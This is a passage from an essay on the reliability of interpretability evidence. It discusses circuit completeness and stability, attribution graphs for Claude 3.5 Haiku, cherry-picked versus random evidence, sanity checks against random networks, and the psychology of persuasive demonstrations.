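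The other side found this compelling but thought a 99% standard was too strict. They argued that models are probably made of many simple rules that interact messily, and that the safety-relevant differences between two models may lie in a few places, which an explanation could cover without being nearly complete. Their best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating earlier words. An explanation of it recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, though a more specific version recovered only 30–40%.

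They also suspected that some of the performance was missing because components had been removed clumsily, not because the explanation was wrong. This has some support, because models rescale their activations at every layer, so removing one component changes the relative size of the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes possibly 30% of the self-repair it measured to this rescaling alone. But the sceptics' worry remains, because a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether the removal was clumsy or there is a mechanism that nobody has found.

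An explanation that recovers half of an attention head's effect can still tell a scientist roughly what the head is for. Both sides could agree that the most demanding use, listing everything in a model to rule out deception, requires a much more complete explanation. A participant who otherwise defended the field put the requirement at something like 99.9%.

### New prompts, new circuits

Researchers now often use automatic methods to find circuits, which lets them repeat the search and compare the results. One measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33.

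*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated the search for circuits on resampled data and found that the circuits changed and were notably less stable in larger models. Circuits found this way were also less faithful to the original model. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to extend the work on GPT-2 small to current systems.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* presents an improved method that substantially reduced the instability caused by resampling. Rephrasing the prompts is a harder problem. The paper found that different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model, so a better search on one template wouldn't reveal the circuits for the others. People can phrase a task in countless ways, and there may be no single circuit that explains all of them. On this view, the indirect-object diagram describes only how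 GPT-2 small handles 15 kinds of sentence.

### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, Anthropic published diagrams with a much narrower scope, each covering a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. They trained a substitute for its MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, and traced the substitute's features instead of the model's neurons. The transcoder approximates the MLPs' outputs using 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons.

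For each prompt, the researchers copied the attention patterns from the original model and added error terms wherever the substitute's activations differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output, which produced an attribution graph. Because these graphs are very large, the researchers removed the less important parts, grouped related features by hand, and drew a simplified diagram of the groups.

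For example, given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital. Together they activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that operates alongside these steps.

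So far this describes the substitute. To check it against Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed each group of features there. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. In the most telling check, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

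If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state shouldn't have produced the new state's capital. The researchers had also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was automatic, because their technique guarantees certain effects in the layers before the intervention ends. They therefore gave the most weight to changes in the model's answer. The experiments don't show how much of the normal answer comes from the two steps, Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin, and how much comes from the memorised link.

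### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They called the published examples existence proofs and a biased sample, and said that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Few of the demonstrations described so far came with a success rate.

A success rate of one in four is excellent for a scientist who can choose what to study, but an auditor who has to explain one particular alarming answer can't switch to an easier prompt and will probably end up without a satisfying graph. The true rate for auditors might be higher or lower, since the researchers said their success rate was hard to quantify, "satisfying" is a matter of judgement, and their prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask.

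The failures also limit what the successes can show about how a model usually works. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts and get 25 readable graphs, 20 of which show the model reasoning in steps. That is 80% of the readable graphs, but the share across all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 20% to 95%, depending on how the model handled the other 75. Those 75 may well differ from the rest, since a computation with a few clean steps is presumably easier to trace than one with hundreds of small influences.

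Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem with rhyming poems. In one graph, features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku started the line that ends with that word, and altering these features changed the ending. This is good evidence that Haiku planned ahead in that poem, but the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they investigated. They couldn't tell whether Haiku doesn't always plan or the substitute model lacked features for some of the planned words.

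It's best to read an attribution graph as an account of one prompt, and the Dallas graph is a well-checked one. Showing that Haiku usually finds capitals by identifying the state first would require testing many cities and phrasings and counting the failures. Lindsey and colleagues mostly keep to the narrow reading, and say that they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but can't guarantee it. However, they also say in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" does several steps of reasoning internally, and a handful of selected graphs can't establish that this is typical.

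They defend the selected cases on other grounds, arguing that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope is judged by the discoveries it makes possible. This is a reasonable way to judge a discovery tool, but it doesn't show that a finding about one prompt holds for most prompts.

### Rebuilding the method elsewhere

Other groups have since made attribution graphs for open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a public software library, reproduces the method on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automatically grouped the features in two graphs about capital cities, and the simplified graphs scored 0.53 and 0.83. When its author swapped in other places, features from early and late layers carried over to different degrees.

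*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the "replacement score" as a measure of reconstruction, meaning how closely the substitute's parts match the original's. The name is misleading, because a true replacement would have to behave like the original when the whole substitute runs on its own, and react in the same way when someone alters it. The paper also reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". For those features, a diagram drawn with the model's own neurons might have been almost as good.

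*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders, without error terms. The pictures kept their layout, objects and style but lost fine detail such as textures and small objects. A language model's replacement may also preserve the general behavior and lose details, but nobody can see that loss at a glance.

How often a substitute gives the same answer as the original varies greatly. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the substitute for a small model agreed with it 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for its substitute for GPT-2 small. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and texts differ, but high agreement on a narrow set of prompts may not hold elsewhere. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the substitute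 works the same way as the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that two different mechanisms can give the same answer in every test, and that a graph such as the one for Dallas directly explains only the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose a task for which researchers already had a circuit, the one about years that Shi and colleagues had tested. It made a graph for a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and looked for features that promote a later year. It found several, along with some surprising features that track whether a number is odd or even. This is a success for the method, although the team selected the clearest features by hand.

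The team then ran the chosen features on about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years. One feature promoted years above roughly 15 and suppressed lower ones, as the 1711 prompt requires, but it did much the same for every other starting year. Another promoted 62 even when the war had begun in 1790. A third had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire notes that these measurements are of each feature in isolation, so the features may still make a proper comparison together. But the labels "later than the starting year" and "later than about 1715" would have fit the first feature equally well if the team had tested only the 1711 prompt.

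## Can a hand-picked example be sound evidence?

Most of the demonstrations described so far looked weaker when tested on cases that nobody had picked. But science has often advanced because one person showed others a single strange thing. Olah and Jermyn defend hand-picked examples with a two-part argument about where hypotheses come from and which patterns to believe.

### Patterns too complex to be noise

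A rich example can suggest a hypothesis that no average would, which is useful when a field must first find out which hypotheses deserve a test. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at that stage, since researchers still dispute whether "features" are the right thing to look for. Physicists trying to explain what powers the Sun in the 1800s were in a similar position, and more precise measurements wouldn't have led them to nuclear physics. By contrast, physicists can now design a gravitational-wave experiment to compare general relativity with one particular rival, because they already have a short list of theories worth testing, and one well-chosen measurement may decide between the two.

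This justifies looking at examples but not yet believing them. To justify belief, Olah and Jermyn propose what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that can't be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study. They describe it as an informal relative of statistical significance. A significance test starts with a prediction and calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme, whereas the signal of structure is a pattern that nobody predicted and that is too elaborate for chance to be a serious explanation.

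Olah and Jermyn give three main examples. The first is Robert Hooke's observation of cells through a microscope in the 1660s. A lens can add a flare or a blur, but it can't add rows of tiny walled chambers. The second is DeepDream, a technique that repeatedly alters an image to strengthen whatever an image classifier detects in it, until eyes and animal faces appear all over the picture. The third is the curve detectors in the classifier InceptionV1, which are neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. The weights that connect these neurons form an orderly pattern, and they say that people can argue about how to interpret the pattern but not about whether something is there.

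They consider such results notable "even if they're cherry picked". The cells Hooke saw would still have been real even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting objects and never mentioned them.

In their defence of qualitative research, Olah and Jermyn also warn that it's exceedingly easy to fool oneself with it. They give the example of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier's answer. Some of these maps look highly structured, but this shouldn't convince anyone, because they mostly repeat the structure of the original image. A researcher has to consider everything else that could have produced a pattern before attributing it to the network.

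### The case against cherry-picking

Some critics of this style of research work on AI safety. They accept illustrations, but object when a paper's argument relies on a series of chosen examples without a systematic test.

One of their complaints is about how many hypotheses a researcher can try. A network has many neurons, far more weights, and a practically unlimited number of possible subnetworks. Someone who looks through many of them and writes up the few that have a coherent interpretation has in effect tested many hypotheses and reported only the successes. Such a search can turn up results even where there is nothing to find. Researchers have made random networks perform a task merely by deleting weights, so a subnetwork that does something interesting may not be a product of training. The choice of task raises the same problem, because papers on circuits often haven't explained why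 they studied one task rather than another.

The critics also worry that if researchers compare methods by their best examples, the field will gradually adopt the methods with the best top results, even if their usual results are poor. Suppose one method scores 10 out of 10 on 1% of cases and 1 on the rest, while another scores 6 on 80% of cases and 2 on the rest. The averages are 1.09 and 5.2. If researchers try each method on 1,000 cases and publish its ten best results, the first method's examples should all score 10 and the second's 6, so readers will prefer the method that nearly always fails.

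The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The critics said the early account of how curve detectors connect was a great hypothesis that the published examples hadn't proved, and they accept that later, more thorough work left little room for doubt. They want exploratory research to continue, as long as people label it as exploratory and it doesn't take up most of the field's effort. But they reject hand-picked evidence as a standard for work whose stated purpose is to keep people safe.

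### What selection does to the evidence

Suppose a dictionary has a million features and a team searches all of it for 20 striking ones. The team will almost certainly find them whether one feature in 10,000 is striking (about 100 in total) or half of them are (about 500,000). Seeing the 20 examples therefore gives readers no reason to favour one rate over the other.

A random sample is very different. If the true share of good features is $r$, the probability of finding exactly 18 good ones among 20 drawn at random is

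$$P(18 \text{ of } 20 \mid r) = 190\, r^{18}(1-r)^2$$

where 190 is the number of ways to choose which two fail. This is about 0.285 if $r$ is 90% and about 0.00018 if $r$ is 50%. The sample therefore favours 90% over 50% by about 1,570 to 1. A sceptic who began by thinking 50% a hundred times more likely should now favour 90% by about 16 to 1. The random sample has this effect although two of its features are bad, while a gallery of 20 perfect ones has none.

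Hand-picked examples regain some of this force if readers know how many candidates they were chosen from. Suppose a team drew 40 features at random and published the best 20, all striking. If half of all features are striking, a draw of 40 will contain at least 20 striking ones 56% of the time. If only one in ten is striking, about one such draw in five billion will. If the team had instead searched a million features to find the same 20, the examples would be uninformative about the whole dictionary.

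An existence claim needs a different calculation, because the danger is that chance produced the pattern. If a team examines $N$ things, would have been impressed by any of $m$ patterns, and each pattern has a probability $q$ of arising by chance in any one thing, then the expected number of impressive accidents is roughly

$$N \times m \times q$$

A team that searches a million small filters (grids of weights) for one with positive and negative weights in the right places to detect an edge may find one by chance. If each filter has nine weights with random signs, the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 512, so about 1,950 of the million filters will match by accident. With 25 weights, the chance is 1 in 33.5 million, and the expected number of accidental matches is only 0.03. But if the team would have been equally excited by any of 1,000 patterns, it should expect about 30. With 100 weights,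 the expected number of accidental matches is below one in a thousand trillion, even if a billion patterns would have been acceptable.

Olah and Jermyn in effect argue that their examples are like the 100-weight filter. The pattern is so detailed that $q$ outweighs any plausible $N$ and $m$, so readers don't need to know how many uninteresting things Hooke looked at. The critics' complaint about untested hypotheses applies fully to simpler patterns, like the nine-weight filter or a feature whose top five passages seem to share a theme.

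A hand-picked example can therefore show that something exists without showing that it is typical. Hooke's picture of cork showed that cork has cells, but it couldn't establish that plants and animals in general consist of them. Biologists reached that conclusion only in the 1830s, after looking at many other tissues.

The filter calculation assumes that a pattern is either a real discovery or random noise. But a pattern far too orderly to be noise can still come from something other than the claimed discovery, such as the input, the layout of the network, or the tool that made the picture. Researchers can check for this by removing what they claim to have found and repeating the analysis, since a pattern that remains must have another source.

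### Saliency maps without the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this check to the kind of picture that Olah and Jermyn later warned about. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of image classifiers, including Inception v3, with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights remained. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. This network reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

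The simplest method, the gradient, calculates how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score for the network's answer. Its map changed when layers lost their learned weights, and so did the map from GradCAM, which uses the last layer that still contains information about where things are in the image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave practically the same map however many layers had lost their learned weights. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and guided backpropagation.

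Other methods gave an ambiguous result that shows why looking at the maps isn't enough. Some of these methods roughly multiply each pixel's brightness by its gradient. Suppose a row of five pixels has brightnesses (0, 0, 9, 8, 0), and the bright ones belong to a handwritten digit. If the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3, 2, 1), the product is (0, 0, 27, 16, 0). If a random network's gradient is (−1, 4, −2, 1, 3), the product is (0, 0, −18, 8, 0). One value changes sign, but both maps highlight the digit, because black pixels stay at zero whatever the gradient is. In the experiments, an outline of the bird in one test photograph remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. The correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the researchers took the signs into account, but stayed high when they ignored the signs.

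Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. Someone who expects an explanation of why the network recognised a bird will probably accept an outline of the bird as that explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticised the test, finding that the results of randomising a network depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a good map, a bad map and a map from a random network may all highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation then both highlighted the object that determined the answer, and both gave visibly different maps for a random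 network.

So guided backpropagation can carry information about a network, at least on tasks designed to reveal it. That doesn't make the original pictures sound evidence. A map that hardly changes when the network loses everything it has learned is no evidence of what the network learned, even if the same method would have been informative about another picture. Adebayo and colleagues presented their work as a step towards better evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods.

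### Readable features in untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of the same models. None of these random versions can write a sensible sentence. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping only the average and spread of the original weights. In another, they used the model before its first step of training.

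The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the explanation to distinguish texts with the right words marked from those with the wrong words marked. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The researchers also ran a control that gave each token a new random embedding (the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer) every time it appeared. Scores for that control were close to chance.

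The control suggests that the random models did so well because a word such as "small" has the same embedding wherever it appears, even in a random network, and the layers above scramble that embedding in roughly the same way each time. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "small" even though the network has learned nothing. One feature from a model with entirely random weights was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". This feature would look tidy in a gallery, but only because of the pattern in the text.

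Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the spread, or entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight words for kindness has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, features mostly stayed specific to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many tokens and still matched their explanations.

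The scores do sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random versions of the smaller models, and they cite earlier work in which the scores separated trained from random single-layer models. In another study they cite, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned something from a trained model.

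Some entries in a gallery are therefore much better evidence than others. A feature whose top passages all contain the same word might have come from an untrained network. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on sentences about the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. A random network would be unlikely to represent all of these with the same direction, so the feature very probably reflects something the model learned.

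### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on unmodified Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B models, with one component of each SAE partly or wholly random. They fixed the features' directions at random values in one baseline, and did the same with the patterns that trigger the features in another. In a third, which they called "soft-frozen", each direction could move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

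The paper's main comparison looks bad for SAEs because the baselines scored about as well as fully trained SAEs. For interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the SAEs 0.90. When the researchers used the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. In an editing test, the researchers tried to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72.

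But the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, and "random" is a generous word for it. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction at that limit can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_0$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to it. The SAE is free to learn $\mathbf{u}$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 is very large. On the other hand, Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they had noticed that the directions in ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points. The baseline may therefore be less artificial than it seems.

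The strictly random versions generally did worse. A fully trained SAE reproduced 85% of the variance in the activations and the soft-frozen one 79%, compared with 58% for fixed random directions and 60% for fixed random triggers. In the editing test, the strict versions scored between 0.57 and 0.63. With random triggers, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. These tests can evidently measure some of what training contributes.

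A gallery still couldn't show the difference, because if 30% of the roughly 74,000 features in such a dictionary pass that mark, there are about 22,000 to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues looked through the best of 200 randomly sampled features and printed a few from their partly random SAEs, with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This gallery is also hand-picked, but it is legitimate because they use it only to show that such features occur.

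The language model was fully trained in all these experiments, which helps to explain the result. Its activations already group related texts together, and some of the tens of thousands of random directions will line up with a group by chance. A readable feature from a random dictionary can therefore reflect real structure in the model, but it can't show that the SAE has found the units the model itself uses.

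To test that more directly, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee good features, although TopK's success in the second test shows that the failure isn't inherent in SAEs. Real features probably also tend to occur together, which the artificial ones didn't.

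It's hard to tell how much of the problem lies in the SAEs and how much in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated each standard test on the same SAE with different random seeds. For detecting a concept with a single feature, two scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small. These thresholds come from a different SAE on the same model, so they are only a rough guide here. Two other tests, not used in the comparison with random baselines, sometimes gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained.

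If a test can barely distinguish good SAEs from each other, it isn't surprising that a weakened SAE scores nearly as well as a good one. Korznikov and colleagues similarly describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity significantly tracked the task, because it ran so many tests. If a scan divides a brain into 10,000 regions and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 regions will seem to respond to the task even if the animal is dead.

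*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem in a worse form. Its simplest example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several measurements of the network's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The paper concedes that the correlations are an easy case, since a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. The harder cases are results far better than chance but no better than a random network would give.

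For those, the paper trains the same probe on 100 randomised copies of the network and counts how many do at least as well as the original. If $k$ of $B$ copies do, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three copies match the original, it is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The results differed between three well-known kinds of probe. A probe for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. A probe for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained network only in the middle layers. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, a result that earlier researchers had presented as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. In the small model Pythia-160m, this probe could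 explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates before the first layer ran. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on it, and by the end of the network the gap between trained and random layers was far too large to be chance.

The evidence for a map of the world therefore holds up, although much of the map is already present in the embeddings. The random copies in that experiment kept the learned embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers add. In the sentiment experiment, a random network passes on enough information about which words occurred for a probe to detect "awful" or "wonderful". A probe's success on the trained network is therefore little evidence of what the network learned to compute, though BERT may still represent sentiment.

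The paper argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting how much a probe can learn or comparing it with a random baseline, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. This is its answer to the possible objection that better methods will fix all these problems without statistics. It explicitly exempts exploratory work, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. On that point it agrees with Olah and Jermyn.

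### Structure that random networks don't imitate

The three original examples of the signal of structure are fairly sound evidence. The weights between curve detectors are the clearest case in a neural network. Unlike a saliency map, a table of weights doesn't depend on a particular image. The weights are random before training. Choosing and sorting the neurons might create a little regularity, but an elaborate pattern across many weights must have come from training.

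DeepDream images need slightly more care because some of their structure comes from the starting photograph, if there is one. The network's architecture may also contribute, since Adebayo and colleagues found that even a single layer of random filters can produce images that look like an edge detector's output. Neither source could produce a dog's face that wasn't in the original photograph, so such faces are good evidence that the network learned something. Swirls and outlines are much weaker evidence.

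Hooke and his readers could compare what they saw under the microscope with familiar objects, and they knew roughly how lenses distort things. Interpretability researchers rarely have that advantage, and few people have any intuition about what a random network looks like through an SAE. Before 2025, many readers would probably have thought a page of tidy features was too orderly to be an accident of the method, even though some of those pages could have come from networks that had learned nothing. "Too complex to be noise" is a sound principle, but applying it to SAE features requires first running the method on a random network as a control, to see what noise looks like.

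Even when the structure is real, more than one account of it may fit the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example with an input that is 0 or 1 and two components, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if either component is 1. If either component is removed, the other still gives the right answer every time. One researcher could therefore publish a perfect circuit containing only A, and another could publish one containing only B, without either making a mistake in the experiment. Discovering that the network uses both requires forcing each component to 1 when the input is 0. Forcing A changes the output to 1, which the circuit containing only B can't explain, and forcing B rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way.

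## Why do vivid demonstrations persuade, and what did they persuade people to do?

Psychologists have studied for decades how vivid messages and scientific-sounding explanations persuade people, but they haven't studied AI demonstrations. Most of the effects they measured are small.

### Vivid messages and plain ones

A vivid message is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. In each experiment, people were randomly given either a vivid or a plain message, such as one with or without photographs. The usual measure of the effect is

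$$d = \frac{\text{average for the vivid version} - \text{average for the plain version}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The combined effect was 0.31 on attitudes and 0.39 on what people said they intended to do. If attitudes in both groups follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that a random reader of the vivid version has about a 59% chance of being more favourable than a random reader of the plain version, where 50% would mean no effect.

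Even this may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22, or about 55% and 56% on the same scale. They describe the findings as unchanged, but although the effects remained statistically significant, both had fallen by more than 40%. They had also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without the figures needed to calculate an effect, which probably raised the average. Their plots were lopsided, which suggests that journals preferred striking results. They concluded that such a bias was unlikely because a formal test for it fell just short of significance, but that conclusion seems too confident.

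The results also varied a lot between experiments. Only three of the 43 experiments directly compared a story with statistics, which is the comparison most like that between a qualitative demonstration and a systematic test. In two of them, the stories changed attitudes by −0.08 and 0.12, both close to zero. In the third, with 118 Dutch internet users, a story changed intentions by 2.22, a very large effect. These three results differ too much to predict what a fourth experiment would find.

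Vivid details can also backfire, perhaps because they distract people from the argument. In two earlier experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, people rated a vivid message as more persuasive, but it didn't change their own attitudes any more than a plain one did. So people who watched Golden Gate Claude spread online may have overestimated how many people it was persuading.

### Explanations that mention the brain

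Research on the "seductive allure" of neuroscience is closer to interpretability, because it tests how people react to claims about what happens inside a mind. In the original 2008 study, people rated good and bad explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble seeing things from someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobes, which explains nothing further.

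According to Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, this extra information made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and neuroscience students, but not to experts. People also find longer explanations more satisfying in general, so perhaps they just liked the extra sentence. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested this with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each contributed separately to how satisfying an explanation was.

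In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) combined 60 experiments with a total of 13,088 participants. They found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, with an average effect of 0.25 (on much the same scale as *d*), but they also found signs of publication bias. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.72. Irrelevant neuroscience could therefore make an explanation considerably more appealing in one setting and slightly less appealing in another.

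The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged whether an explanation was convincing or gave a verdict as mock jurors. This matters for attribution graphs because Lindsey and colleagues reported how often their graphs gave them "satisfying insight", and a feeling of insight may be the easiest kind of judgement to inflate. But these researchers were experts, and expertise seems to offer some protection.

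In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise. People at every level still preferred the good explanations to the bad ones, though by a surprisingly small margin. In a classroom exercise with 887 students, the neuroscience sentence seemed to harm the good explanation, which scored 0.83 without it and 0.28 with it on a scale from −2 to 2. That exercise used only one finding, and the ratings varied considerably from year to year.

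### Brain pictures

Many researchers came to believe that pictures of brains were especially persuasive, largely because of a 2008 study in which people agreed more with a news article about brain scans when it included a picture of a brain. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total. When they combined their results with the original data, the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (confidence interval 0 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original study.

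They also repeated the study of bad explanations five times. Across these repeats and the original, neuroscience wording raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the scale, compared with about 2% for the brain picture. This comparison may understate the effect of pictures, because the news article was already full of neuroscience, leaving little for a picture to add.

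If these findings apply to interpretability at all, a feature's label may persuade readers more than the highlighted passages or the diagrams. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer an explanation that includes a label for the phenomenon, even if the label is empty. "The chatbot praised the poem because its flattery feature was active" could be such an explanation. If researchers called the feature "flattery" only because it was active on flattering text, readers learn little more from the sentence than that the chatbot was flattering. It becomes a real explanation once researchers show that turning the feature down stops the praise.

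However, the psychologists chose neuroscience they knew was irrelevant, whereas a model's features may well be relevant to its behaviour. A reader who becomes more confident after seeing a well-tested feature may be responding correctly to the evidence.

### People who use interpretability tools

A 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues gives a more direct reason for concern. It found that data scientists over-trusted and misused interpretability tools that show how much each input contributed to a prediction. These were professionals using the tools on the kind of problem the tools were built for, so training in machine learning evidently doesn't prevent the mistake.

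Those tools are older and simpler than SAEs. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested whether a feature gallery, a steered chatbot or a circuit diagram makes people overestimate a method. Borowski and colleagues tested how well images helped people predict a network's responses, which is a different question. A simple experiment would be to give some readers a hand-picked gallery and others a random sample from the same dictionary, ask both groups what share of all the features they expect to be readable, and compare their answers with the true share.

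Without such experiments, the best evidence is what people wrote after seeing a demonstration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, gives an unusually detailed account. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for his book with Nate Soares, describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce in late 2024. Chatbots at the time often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce had collected the texts that most strongly activated each part of a small Llama model and trained another model to summarise them in English. When the Llama model gave the wrong answer, some of the most active parts had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. September 11 comes after September 9, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the parts associated with dates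 and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded as soon as the demonstration ended. It was the first time he had seen anyone find an influence on a model's thinking and remove it to fix a mistake. But he noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial, and that knowing roughly what millions of numbers relate to is different from knowing everything about what one of them means. Though clearly impressed, he took the demonstration as evidence only that such a fix was possible. This is one person's account, and he had strong reasons to remain pessimistic.

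### The press in May 2024

Journalists covered *Scaling Monosemanticity* within days, mostly with caution. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) said the work raised the prospect that language models "might some day be much easier to understand and control". The article says researchers had mapped "portions" of the model's mind, a qualification missing from the headline.

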